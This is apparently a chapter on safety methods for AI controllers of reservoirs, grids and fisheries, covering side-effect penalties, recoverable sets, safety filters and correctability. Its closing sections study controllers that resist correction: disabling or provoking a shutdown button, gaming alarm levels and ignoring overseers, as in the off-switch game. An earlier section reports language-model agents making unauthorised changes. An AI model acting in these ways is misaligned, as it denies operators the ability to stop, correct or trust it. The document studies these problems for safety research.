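The simplest penalty applies when the controller can no longer return to where it started. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a test that shows why this isn't enough. A gridworld is a small simulated world in which the controller moves one square at a time. A box blocks the way to a goal worth 50 points, and the controller loses 1 point for each move. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways, from where the controller can push it back. A hidden score subtracts 10 points for pushing the box into the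 corner, but the controller receives only the ordinary reward, so it has no incentive to take the longer route.

A penalty for being unable to return doesn't change this. Even after the sideways push, the controller can't restore the exact starting position, because pushing the box back leaves the controller on the other side of it. Both routes therefore receive the maximum penalty, and the controller still takes the shorter one. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that this penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. If the task requires an irreversible step, such as breaking eggs for an omelette, further damage adds nothing to the penalty. A hydropower controller would have the same problem. The water it releases never flows back up the river, so a normal release would receive the same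 penalty as one that flooded a village.

### Relative reachability

To make the penalty depend on the size of the loss, Krakovna and colleagues compare how easily the controller can reach every possible state, not just the starting one:

d(s; b) = average over all states x of max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

R(s; x) is the reachability of x from s. It equals γⁿ if the quickest route takes n steps, and zero if there is no route. The discount γ makes distant states count for less. Because of the max, the controller is penalised for losing options but not rewarded for gaining them.

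Suppose a reservoir can be full, half full, empty or collapsed, meaning that the dam has failed. Each state is one step from the next in that order, but the reservoir can't leave the collapsed state. The discount is 0.9 per step and the baseline is half full.

| State to reach | From half | From empty | Loss if empty | From collapsed | Loss if collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.90 |
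| Half | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| Empty | 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Collapsed | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.0475 | | 0.70 |

The penalty for a collapsed dam is about fifteen times the penalty for an empty reservoir, so a designer can deter the first without forbidding the second. If a policy that destroyed the dam would earn an extra reward of 10, β would have to be just over 14.3 to make that policy unattractive. The penalty for emptying the reservoir would then be about 0.68, and the controller could still empty it in a drought if the water was worth more than that.

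The example also shows a weakness in the formula. The penalty for filling the reservoir is 0.068, higher than for emptying it, because a full reservoir is further from collapse and the formula counts collapse as an option. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight. If collapse has a weight of zero, filling and emptying receive the same penalty, but someone then has to decide which states are worth keeping within reach.

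### Preserving goals and future tasks

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the fact that designers often get the reward wrong. They can correct it later, but the correction is useless if the controller has already destroyed what the right reward depends on. Attainable utility preservation therefore gives the controller a set of auxiliary goals and penalises any change in how well it could pursue them:

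reward = R(s, a) − λ · Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the controller could eventually score on auxiliary goal i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. λ plays the same role as β. Suppose a reservoir controller has two auxiliary goals, supplying farms and leaving room for floodwater. If it does nothing now, it could score 10 on the first and 4 on the second. After a large release, it could score 7 and 6. The scores change by 3 and 2, which add up to 5, and the scores for doing nothing add up to 14. With λ at 0.67, the penalty for the release is 0.67 × 5/14, or about 0.24.

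The formula counts gains as well as losses to discourage the controller from disabling its off switch. If someone would switch the controller off if it did nothing, disabling the switch preserves all its options, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage it from doing so. However, counting gains would also penalise a controller for restocking a depleted fishery, because this would make several goals easier to achieve.

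The future-tasks method, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, derives a similar rule from one assumption, that people will later want the controller to do something else in the same environment. The controller earns a bonus for being able to do it. If nothing in the environment is random, the bonus is

β · D · Σ F(i) · min(γⁿ, γᵐ)

F(i) is the probability of future task i, n is the number of steps the task would take from the current state, and m is the number from the baseline. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. Taking the smaller of the two values gives the controller no extra reward for preserving an option that would have disappeared anyway.

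In the reservoir example, suppose the four states are equally likely future tasks. Leaving β and D aside, the bonus is 0.9025 for ending half full, 0.855 for empty and 0.2025 for collapsed. Compared with half full, the bonus is again 0.0475 lower for empty and 0.70 lower for collapsed, so without randomness this method gives the controller the same incentives as relative reachability.

### Choosing the baseline

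All these methods need a baseline, and each common choice can lead to its own kind of bad behaviour.

| Baseline | What the designer compares with | Known fault |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The system when the controller began | Blocks natural and human change |
| Inaction from the start | The system if the controller had never acted | Can reward undoing the wanted effect |
| Stepwise inaction | The system if the controller had skipped only its latest action | Gives no reason to clean up after an earlier action |

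In one gridworld, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, both the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties led the controller to take the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi is irreversible. A river controller with this baseline might hold back a seasonal flood or try to stop people from removing a dam.

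In another gridworld, the controller earns 50 points for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt before it falls off and breaks. When the penalty compared the result with what would have happened if the controller had never acted, the comparison was with a broken vase, so most versions of the penalty led the controller to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A controller rewarded for reflooding a wetland could drain it again afterwards for the same reason.

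Stepwise inaction, which Turner and colleagues introduced, removes this incentive by penalising each action only once, when the controller takes it. Designers usually add a forecast of what would happen if the controller did nothing after the action, to catch delayed harm. But the forecast can remove the controller's reason to prevent that harm. In an example from the 2020 study, a controller has to open a door to go shopping, and wind will then knock over a vase unless the controller closes the door. It receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards.

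The 2020 study therefore returned to comparing with inaction from the start. To stop the controller from undoing its own work, the designer would keep rewarding it for as long as the task stays done. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that a continuing reward gives the controller a reason to avoid being switched off, and that some tasks have no clear end. They consider the problem unsolved. A later method, in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025), still compares with stepwise inaction and penalises only negative changes.

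### Results in gridworlds

Turner and colleagues compared several versions of the penalty in five gridworlds. An ordinary controller failed three by cornering a box, bumping into a person and disabling an off switch. Relative reachability, with its original baseline and a penalty only for losses, failed the off-switch and vase tests. Attainable utility preservation passed all five, even though its auxiliary goals were random. In a separate test, as few as five random goals were enough. Random goals work because many goals depend on the same things, such as being able to move the box.

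However, the version that passed every test had a perfect model of the gridworld and looked nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test, because disabling the switch made little difference to its options until a later step. When λ was above 1, the controller never reached the goal, because reaching it ended the run and made every auxiliary goal unattainable.

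The future-tasks study used harder puzzles in which the controller collects coins that then disappear, so completing the task is always irreversible. The table gives the average number of unwanted effects per run.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | One box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
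| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, with baseline, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method with a baseline avoided every unwanted effect until the puzzle became too large for the computer's memory. A neural network that estimated the same quantity could handle three boxes, but it left about a third of the damage. The neural network's results are more relevant to a river or a grid, because these have far more states than any of the puzzles.

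### Learning which states are irreversible

A controller can also learn from people which states it can't recover from. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots this way. A person labels some of the states a robot has visited as reversible or irreversible, and a neural network learns to predict the labels for the others. The robot receives a very low reward in irreversible states, and it requests a reset when the network estimates a less than 50% chance that its current state is reversible.

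The method needs few labels because once a robot enters an irreversible state, every later state is irreversible too. The person can label the middle state of a run, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on, which takes about ten labels for a run of 1,000 states. In a maze, an average of 3,260 labels covered 200,000 states. In two object-handling tasks, the robots needed 80 and 124 resets, or roughly one per 25,000 steps. Some earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many.

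Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the network may miss irreversible states if the robot first encounters them late in training, and that thousands of labels are still a lot. Applying the method to a river faces a bigger obstacle, because the robots learned by getting stuck and having someone rescue them. Nobody can reset a collapsed fish stock 80 times, so training would have to happen in a simulator that already modelled the collapse.

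*Learning to Undo* (2025) combines an estimate of reversibility with a rollback operation, which returns the system to an earlier state. In two simple test environments, the combination reduced catastrophic failures by more than 99% and raised the total reward by 55–66%. When the researchers removed one part at a time, they found that the rollback was critical and that, without it, part of the reversibility estimate made results worse. This is discouraging for physical systems, which have no rollback operation.

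### Language-model agents

An agent built on a language model can cause side effects while doing what the user asked. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The agents changed something without authorisation in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Many of these cases involved ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked first. When the request was clear, agents made unauthorised changes in 4.1% of successful runs. Unauthorised changes were about twice as common when records depended on each other or related items were in different tools. The test checked whether changes were authorised, not whether they caused harm, so many of them may have been easy to undo.

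Such an agent has too many possible actions for anyone to calculate every state it could reach, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) has people write down which actions undo which others. Before each change, a program searches for a sequence that would reverse it, scores the sequence by its weakest step and blocks the change if the score is below 0.8. In simulated customer service, this raised the average task score in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on airline tasks, but stronger models often did worse, and the score of one fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on retail tasks. The study didn't measure how much harm the blocking prevented.

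People may also disagree about what can be undone. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 software tools into five classes of reversibility. When Sufi later rated 148 of them with AI help, 75 ratings matched the original class, and 67 of the others were more cautious. Some ratings differed because of assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders had already seen the change. Waghmare and Sufi also found that restoring a saved file could erase edits someone else had made since. Undoing a decision in a shared physical system can do similar damage, as when an agency withdraws a promise of water after the farmers have planted orchards because of it.

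In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) penalise specific harmful actions during training, such as deleting a database, when a program can detect them reliably. In a test with real computer commands, harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per run. Task success showed no statistically significant change, but it was only about 10% with or without the penalty. When Li and Shi trained agents on the penalty alone, without a reward for finishing the task, success fell to zero in every training run, because doing nothing is the easiest way to avoid a penalty.

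*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers and adjusts λ after each success or failure. It is reasonable to learn the right λ from software mistakes, but not from dam failures.

### What a real river or grid would need

None of these studies tested a river or a power grid, where even choosing a baseline would be a problem. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a motorway, where doing nothing leads to a crash. For a dam, doing nothing could mean shutting the gates or leaving them as they are, and either could be disastrous in a flood. On a grid, if every generator held its present output while demand rose, the frequency would fall. The operators' existing rule would be a better baseline, but the penalty would then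 exclude any harm the rule already does. If Harris Dam's old pattern of releases had been the baseline, a controller would have received no penalty for continuing to disrupt the Tallapoosa River.

The controller also needs a model that correctly predicts what people can still recover. In the reservoir example, if the model wrongly includes a one-step route from collapsed back to empty, the penalty for collapse drops from 0.70 to 0.09. This kind of error is likely for an ecosystem with an unknown threshold, because the penalty depends on the same knowledge that designers lack when they try to set a limit directly.

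Counting every state is impossible. The ten adjustable generators in the simulated grid described earlier would alone give about 95 trillion pairs of states to compare. People would instead have to choose a short list of functions to preserve, such as supplying a town through a dry summer, letting fish spawn, or surviving the loss of any one power line. These could serve as the auxiliary goals in attainable utility preservation. As with any definition of reversibility by function, the penalty would not cover a loss that nobody listed.

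The discount has to suit the slowest option on the list. With γ at 0.99 per day, an option that takes ten years to use is worth practically nothing, so the controller could destroy it without a noticeable penalty. The model would also have to look much further ahead than the nine steps that were enough for a gridworld, because a lake can take decades to respond.

Like a fixed penalty for collapse, this penalty does little to deter a controller from taking small risks of disaster. In the reservoir example, a 5% chance of collapse carries an average penalty of 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035, which is less than the penalty for emptying the reservoir for certain. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes ranking low impact above the ordinary task, with weights large enough that no task reward could outweigh it. The proposal is theoretical, and it might be too restrictive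 on a river, where every release changes somebody's options and the controller might never open the gates. It seems more practical to rule out collapse with a hard limit and use the penalty for smaller losses that people are willing to trade against water or electricity.

A reservoir with good records would be a sensible place to start, because its water balance is simple and engineers can test a model against past floods and droughts. They could first show the operator the calculated loss of options beside each recommended release, without including it in any controller's reward. If the calculated loss was high for releases that experienced operators considered routine, or low for ones they would refuse to make, the engineers could correct the model or the list of functions before a controller acted on either. A power grid would be harder. The method Albustami and Taha propose could predict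 which plants would disconnect in the next few seconds, but the penalty would also require an estimate of how long restoring supply would take.

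## Keeping the system where recovery is still possible

A hard limit prevents collapse only if it stops the controller early enough. A shrinking fish stock can pass a point after which no permitted cut in fishing will save it, even while fish are still plentiful. Designers can calculate where that point lies and forbid any action that would take the system past it, instead of penalising the controller for getting close.

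### The recoverable set

The recoverable set contains every state from which some permitted course of action keeps the system acceptable indefinitely. The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin, who developed the theory, called it the viability kernel. Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*, give a definition that amounts to

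Viab(K) = {s in K : some policy in Π, starting from s, keeps the system in K forever}

Here K is the set of acceptable states and Π is the set of policies that people can carry out. A related set, the capture basin, contains the states from which people can reach a chosen target in finite time, even if those states are unacceptable. The capture basin is closer to the earlier definition of a reversible action, which depends on returning to an acceptable condition.

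A state can be acceptable today without being recoverable. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) gives the example of a lake next to a farm, where from some states even the most severe control cannot stop the system from eventually breaking its limits. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) describes conditions in which two populations both grow at their minimum permitted levels. This growth does not prove that the system is safe, because a larger population of one species can make the other decline, so managers still have to calculate which states are recoverable.

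The recoverable set also differs from a "safe operating space", a term from research on planetary boundaries, the global limits on pressures such as carbon in the atmosphere. *Impacts of biodiversity-dependent ecosystem service debts on the safe operating space* (Eppinga, Pérez-Cárdenas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for the combinations of environmental conditions and harvesting at which a stable, sustainable state exists. But even under those conditions, a system can be heading for collapse, depending on the state it started in.

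### A limit for the harvest model

The harvest model from the section on regime shifts illustrates all three ideas. Suppose an agency considers the fishery acceptable while the stock is at least 1, and can never cut the fishing pressure below 2. At that pressure, stocks above 2 move toward 7.32 and stocks below 2 move toward 0.68. The recoverable set is every stock of 2 or more. A stock of 1.5 would remain acceptable for about four more units of time, but the agency could not stop it from eventually falling below 1. A pressure of 2 would still be inside the safe operating space, because the healthy stock of 7.32 is stable at that pressure.

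The set of recoverable stocks depends on the agency's powers as well as on the fish. If the agency could cut the pressure to 1.5, every acceptable stock would be recoverable. If it could go no lower than 2.5, only stocks above about 3.7 would be recoverable.

A limit of 2 works only if the agency knows the stock exactly. If the true stock may be 20% below the measured one, a measured stock of 2.5 could mean a true stock of 2, so the agency has to set the limit at 2.5. Other errors and delays raise the limit further.

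| What the agency allows for | Lowest safe measured stock |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 |
| True stock up to 20% below the measurement | 2.5 |
| Also, fish grow 5% more slowly than in the model | 2.9 |
| Also, boats keep fishing at a pressure of 3 for one unit of time before a cut takes effect | 3.8 |

Kittel and colleagues call a state a shelter if the system stays acceptable from there without management. States in the secure region of the climate model that Strnad and colleagues used are examples. Suppose boats would fish at a pressure of 2.5 if nobody regulated them. Stocks above 3.7 are then in a shelter, while stocks between 2 and 3.7 are safe only while someone keeps the pressure down. In some systems, people can return to a shelter only by passing through unacceptable conditions. They must then choose between a bad period now and depending on management indefinitely.

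### Filters and backup controllers

A filter enforces the limit by checking each action before the equipment carries it out. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines a perfect filter as one that changes only actions that could take the system out of the largest possible recoverable set.

Suppose the fishery's stock is 3 and a learned controller proposes a pressure of 3 for one unit of time. The filter's model predicts a stock of 2.3, so the filter allows the action. If the controller proposes the same pressure again, the model predicts a stock of 1.5, which is acceptable but not recoverable. The filter therefore substitutes the nearest pressure it can allow, about 2.45, which leaves the stock just above 2.

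This filter lets the controller go right up to the boundary, where a small shock could push the stock over. A control barrier function limits how fast the system may move towards the boundary, and the permitted speed falls to zero at the boundary. *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (2026) tests this on a simulated grid with 39 nodes, using the electronic converters that connect solar plants and batteries. The filters helped contain the frequency, but the grid could still break its limits when a filter reacted too slowly or a converter had no more power to supply.

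Another design uses a simpler backup controller that takes over near the boundary. Before allowing an action, the filter simulates the action and then the backup controller's response. If the simulation reaches a state known to be safe, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately. The designer only has to show that the backup works from wherever it takes over, and doesn't have to calculate the whole recoverable set. If the backup needs time to act, as in the last row of the table, it has to take over earlier.

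Oh and colleagues tried this on a simulated car that had to avoid walls and pillars. With the first filter, the car had no collisions in five training runs on each of two tasks. With a second filter, which used a neural network to estimate which states were safe, it had some collisions but fewer than with standard learning methods. A stationary car is safe, which gave the first filter an advantage that many infrastructure systems lack. A power grid, for example, can't stop while its controller computes the next action.

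### The N−1 rule

Grid operators have long applied the same logic through the N−1 rule, which requires that a grid with N components be able to keep running after it loses any one of them.

Suppose two parallel lines supply a city, and each can carry 1,000 megawatts. If they carry 1,400 megawatts between them, both are well within their limits. But if one fails, the other has to carry all 1,400 and overloads. The N−1 rule therefore limits the pair to 1,000 megawatts. After a failure, operators have to adjust the grid until it can survive another.

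*Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) applies a weaker version of the rule by restricting a learned controller to grid layouts in which a single unplanned outage does not automatically cause a blackout.

The N−1 rule is practical because operators can list the components and simulate each loss in turn. It offers much less protection when many components fail for the same reason, as the power plants did in the Iberian blackout. It also covers only the problems operators test for, so a grid can pass a check for overloaded lines and still have too little voltage margin.

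### Tests on learned controllers

*Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues, 2025) added an N−1 check to a learned controller on a simulated grid with 118 substations. The controller reroutes power within substations when a line is more than 90% loaded. The check takes the controller's top ten actions, simulates the loss of each line under each action, and picks the action with the lowest worst-case loading.

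With the check, the typical survival time rose from 1,479 to 1,566 steps, out of 2,016 in a simulated week. The average score rose only from 43.84 to 44.43, and the median score fell slightly. Scores varied by more than 3 points between sets of runs, so the check may have made little real difference. The study also left out one line whose loss always causes a cascade. Because of that line, no controller could make the simulated grid fully satisfy the N−1 rule.

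*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) reports a small test in which a filter made a larger difference after a forced line outage. On a 14-node grid, the learned controller survived an average of 50 out of 200 steps without the filter and 158 with it. A controller that had the filter and chose from a restricted set of actions survived all 200. These averages come from only 20 runs. On a larger grid, the controller survived all 200 steps even without a filter, so that test could not show a gain in survival.

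Water pumps provide the clearest example of the cost of safety. In *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated rooftop tanks on 20 buildings for a year. A learned controller saves money by pumping more when electricity is cheap, but the tanks also supply water for firefighting. The study's risk score rises when a tank is far from half full or the pumps draw a lot of power. A safety filter calculates what a trusted conventional controller would have done in the same conditions, and keeps the learned controller's total risk below a fixed multiple of the conventional controller's.

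| Controller | Average energy cost | Worst-case risk | Worst-case risk with noisier demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted controller | $7,344 | 2.04 | 4.09 |
| Learned, risk limited to 1.4 times the trusted controller's | $6,872 | 2.76 | 4.36 |
| Learned, risk limited to 1.8 times | $6,690 | 3.40 | 5.68 |
| Learned, no filter | $6,169 | 6.17 | 11.00 |

The stricter filter kept about 40% of the savings and removed most of the extra risk. It never exceeded its limit in the tests, and Yang and colleagues proved that it cannot if their assumptions about the system hold. But the limit is relative to the trusted controller, so if that controller lets a tank run low, the learned one may do so too.

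Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, tested a handover to a backup controller on a simulated local grid. Several neural networks estimate the outcome of each action. When they disagree strongly, which suggests that conditions are unlike those in training, a conventional optimisation program takes over. With a sensitive trigger, the program took over in 75.8% of test episodes and removed 94% of the excess cost of broken limits in critical states. With a less sensitive trigger, it took over in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88% of that cost.

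These are good results for safety, but the learned controller was fully in charge in only a minority of the test episodes. To judge whether it is worth having, an operator would need to know how often the handover happens on ordinary days.

### Acting in stages

People often have to start with a small permitted region and enlarge it, because they may have no data from the states they need to know about. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) describes a way to do this with a filter. The method uses one batch of data to propose a larger region and a separate batch to test whether the controller can stay inside it. The filter uses the larger region only if it passes. Keeping the batches separate matters because a region chosen to fit one set of data will tend to look safe on that data.

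In a fishery or a river basin, people can also limit the area of a trial. If an agency changes the catch in one of ten similar bays, a collapse there affects a tenth of the fishery, as long as the fish don't move between bays. A sensible rule, borrowed from N−1, is to keep each stage small enough that the whole system would survive if that stage failed completely. In the earlier example of 20 power plants on a grid that can lose two, engineers would first install a new AI controller at no more than two plants. Even if a shared fault then disconnected both, the grid would keep running.

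The pause between stages has to be long enough for the effects to appear. The harvest model responds more slowly near its threshold. At a pressure of 2, 90% of the effect of a small change appears within about 5 units of time, but at 2.6 it takes about 60. A fixed timetable would therefore become too fast as the fishery got closer to collapse. It is safer to wait until the measurements have settled, and to take smaller steps if they settle more slowly each time.

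Even that may not be enough when part of the damage is delayed. Eppinga and colleagues model people who harvest trees that many other species depend on. After a forest shrinks, species continue to die out for decades, and the people gradually lose the services those species provided. In some simulations, the system seemed to recover from a sudden loss of trees and then collapsed. Eppinga and colleagues conclude that recent stability is not reliable evidence that a system is within its safe operating space. This is a theoretical result, but it suggests that managers should also measure slow changes, such as the number of species, during a pause.

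### Limits of the method

The main weakness is that the boundary may be unknown or may move. In the fishery table, a 5% error in the growth rate raises the safe limit from 2.5 to 2.9. The error could be much larger for a real stock, and a warmer sea might change the growth rate while the filter is in use. A filter with an outdated model would keep approving actions that were no longer safe. People therefore need to recalculate the set as conditions change, and to tighten the limit when the system does worse than the model predicted.

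Many systems are also too large for an exact calculation. The usual method divides the range of each variable into steps and checks every combination. With 100 steps per variable, three variables give a million combinations and six give a trillion. Oh and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables, but the 118-substation grid has 4,295 measurements.

Designers often don't need the full recoverable set. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) points out that any region in which people can keep the system indefinitely lies inside that set. Staying in such a region is safe but rules out some harmless actions. A neural network can estimate a larger region, but without a guarantee of safety, as the car's collisions showed.

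Caution can also reduce the yield. Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does not lower the long-run reward compared with the best policy that never breaks the limits. A policy that takes more risk may still achieve a higher reward, as in the two-state model, where the best policy led to collapse. Forbidding any risk of collapse in that model would reduce the value by about 5%. In the harvest model, the loss could be close to zero. Even the strictest limit in the table, 3.8, is below the healthy stock at every pressure the fishery can sustain, so it would rarely affect the catch in a normal year.

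If shocks can be of any size, recovery isn't certain from any state, because a disease could wipe out even a large stock. The designer then has to require a probability, such as a 99% chance that the system stays acceptable for 50 years, and people have to decide whether the remaining 1% risk is tolerable.

Finally, a filter may reach a point where every available action breaks a limit, and bad filter design can cause this. Suppose the trusted pump controller has a total risk of 10 and the learned one has 14, which is its limit of 1.4 times the trusted total. In the next hour, the trusted controller would have its tank almost exactly half full and add only 0.1 to its total. The learned controller may then add only 0.14, which could be impossible if its own tank is low. Yang and colleagues prevent this by holding back part of the permitted risk, and they hold back more when the two tank levels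 are further apart.

Outside events can have the same effect. If floodwater enters a full reservoir faster than the river below can safely carry it, every gate setting either floods land downstream or endangers the dam. The filter needs an order of priority for such cases, and people should agree on it before the flood. When every action on their test grid failed the N−1 check, Hassouna and colleagues had the controller choose the one that loaded the lines least, assuming no further failure. Malik's filter replaced a blocked action with no action, and after the forced outages the most heavily loaded line still reached an average of 114% of its capacity. At a dam, the same default would leave the gates where they were while the water rose.

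## Stopping, overriding and replacing an AI controller

If a dam's controller doesn't adjust the gates as the water rises, the people responsible must be able to take over. Correctability is their ability to stop, override, retrain or replace a controller in time. Reversibility is the ability to undo what the controller has already done to the river, and a system can have either one without the other.

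Suppose an operator switches off a dam's controller within a minute of noticing that it has released far too much water. The controller is correctable, but the flood is already on its way to a village. Now suppose a supplier's software runs a water company's pumps remotely, under a contract that gives the company's staff no access. If the software lets a tank run low one evening, the mistake is easy to reverse, because the tank is full again by morning. But the staff can't stop the software from making the same mistake the next evening, and one day there may be a fire while the tank is low.

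An operator who overrides a water release changes one decision and leaves the controller running. Stopping the controller ends all its decisions, so something else must operate the gates. Retraining can remove a fault permanently, but it takes time and needs data from the conditions in which the fault appeared. Replacement is slow unless a second controller is ready. A company that can retrain its controller but not override it cannot correct a bad decision right away.

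### Correcting a controller in time

Somebody has to detect that something is wrong, work out the cause, get permission to act, and act. The system then needs time to respond. Correction comes before the threshold if

T(detect) + T(diagnose) + T(authorise) + T(act) + T(respond) < T(remaining)

where T(remaining) is the time before the system reaches the threshold.

In the harvest model from the section on regime shifts, if the fishing pressure is 2.3 and rises by 0.05 a year as the fleet grows, it will reach the threshold of about 2.60 in six years. Surveys take two years to show a clear decline, and scientists take another to rule out a run of cold winters as the cause. The government then takes two years to approve a cut, the boats take one to comply, and the stock takes one to respond. These steps take seven years in total, a year longer than the pressure takes to reach the threshold.

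The agency might still save the stock with a large cut, because the stock falls slowly just above the threshold. But the estimate of six years is uncertain too. If the fish grow 5% more slowly than the model assumes, the threshold is about 2.47, and the pressure reaches it in three and a half years.

The agency could agree in advance that a certain survey result will trigger a cut. Authorisation would then take almost no time, and the total would fall to five years. For the Christmas Island pipistrelle, authorisation was the slow step, at about three years. The agency could also halve the fleet's growth, which would double the time remaining to twelve years. Slowing the change helps even if nobody can speed up the science.

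The Iberian grid collapsed 27 seconds after the transformer near Granada disconnected, which is too fast for anyone to diagnose a fault and get permission to act. People therefore have to decide in advance which readings will trigger which automatic response. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends such "circuit breakers" for accidental loss of control, for example when several AI systems interact faster than people can supervise them. They are modelled on the automatic halts on stock exchanges and the emergency shutdown of nuclear reactors. For an AI that deliberately works against its operators, Gruetzemacher recommends that people authorise each stronger measure in turn.

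Without prior agreement on what counts as an emergency, the authorisation step may begin with an argument about whether there is one. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over general-purpose AI should trigger an emergency response.

Automatic responses can themselves cause harm. In Spain, the relays that protected individual power plants helped bring down the grid. A circuit breaker that switched off identical AI controllers at 20 plants in the same second could cause a similar failure, unless a backup was ready to run all 20.

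### Why a controller might resist correction

The time condition assumes that the controller doesn't interfere. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) examines what happens if it does. The paper calls an AI system corrigible if it tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate them, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as the system changes or builds new ones. Correctability is broader because it also depends on the staff, their authority and the fallback (the simpler automation or manual operation that takes over when the AI is off).

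One worry is that a system that maximises a reward can usually collect more of it by staying on. Suppose a controller would get a reward of 10 if it keeps running, and there is a 20% chance that operators will press a shutdown button. If the designer gives it 4 for shutting down, its average reward is 8.8. It would do better by giving up 1 to disable the button, which would leave it with 9. If the designer gives it 15 for shutting down, the average is 11, but giving up 1 to make the operators press the button would leave it with 14. It might do this by deliberately alarming them. Only a shutdown reward close to 10 removes both incentives.

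The right number changes whenever the controller's prospects change, so researchers have tried to adjust it automatically. Under a method called utility indifference, the reward after a press is

S + E[N | no press] − E[S | press]

Here N is the ordinary reward, S is the reward for shutting down properly, and E is the average the controller expects. The two added terms make up for the reward the controller would have received if the button had not been pressed, so it gains nothing by changing the chance of a press.

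Soares and colleagues show that this compensation creates two new problems. The first appears when the controller builds other systems. In their example, an agent on a construction site writes the software for the heavy machinery. The agent will not give up even the smallest amount of value to make the machinery obey the shutdown button, because the compensation cancels any loss from a bad shutdown.

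The second problem is that an agent can gain by arranging to be switched off when it is unlucky. Suppose the agent earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, for an average of 5. If it builds a device that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The average without a press is then 10, so the agent also receives 10 in compensation after a press. Similarly, a reservoir controller could gain by getting itself switched off in every dry year.

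Soares and colleagues also reject adding a penalty for blocking the shutdown button, because the agent would still gain from finding a way around the penalty's wording. They conclude that no known reward meets all their requirements.

How much of this applies to a dam or a grid depends on what the controller can do. Soares and colleagues point out that a simple program is easy to stop at the press of a button. Stopping a system becomes harder when it can work out how to disable the button, mislead the operators or build a successor without the button. A cooling controller that picks from a list of settings can't do any of these things, but an agent with broad access to a company's computers might be able to.

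A simple controller can still learn to avoid interruption, even if it has no concept of a switch. If operators in the simulator take over whenever the water passes an alarm level, and the reward then stops, training will favour policies that keep the reading just below the alarm. This is harmless if the alarm level marks the real danger, but a problem if the controller can hold the reading down at one gauge while the water rises elsewhere.

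### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, propose a controller that tries to do what people value but is unsure what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person decide. Its gain from asking, compared with the better of the other two choices, is

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is the value of the action to people and π(U) is the probability that the person allows it.

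Suppose a controller is considering a large release from a reservoir. There is an 80% chance that the release is worth +10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −20, perhaps because people are camping downstream. Releasing the water unasked is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the controller asks and the operators always judge correctly, they allow only the good releases, and asking is worth 8. If they make the wrong choice with probability ε, asking is worth

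0.8 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.2 × 20 × ε = 8 − 12ε

This is more than 4 only when ε is below one third. If the operators are worse than that, a controller that optimizes only for the result does better by ignoring them. The threshold also depends on the probability the controller assigns to the release being good.

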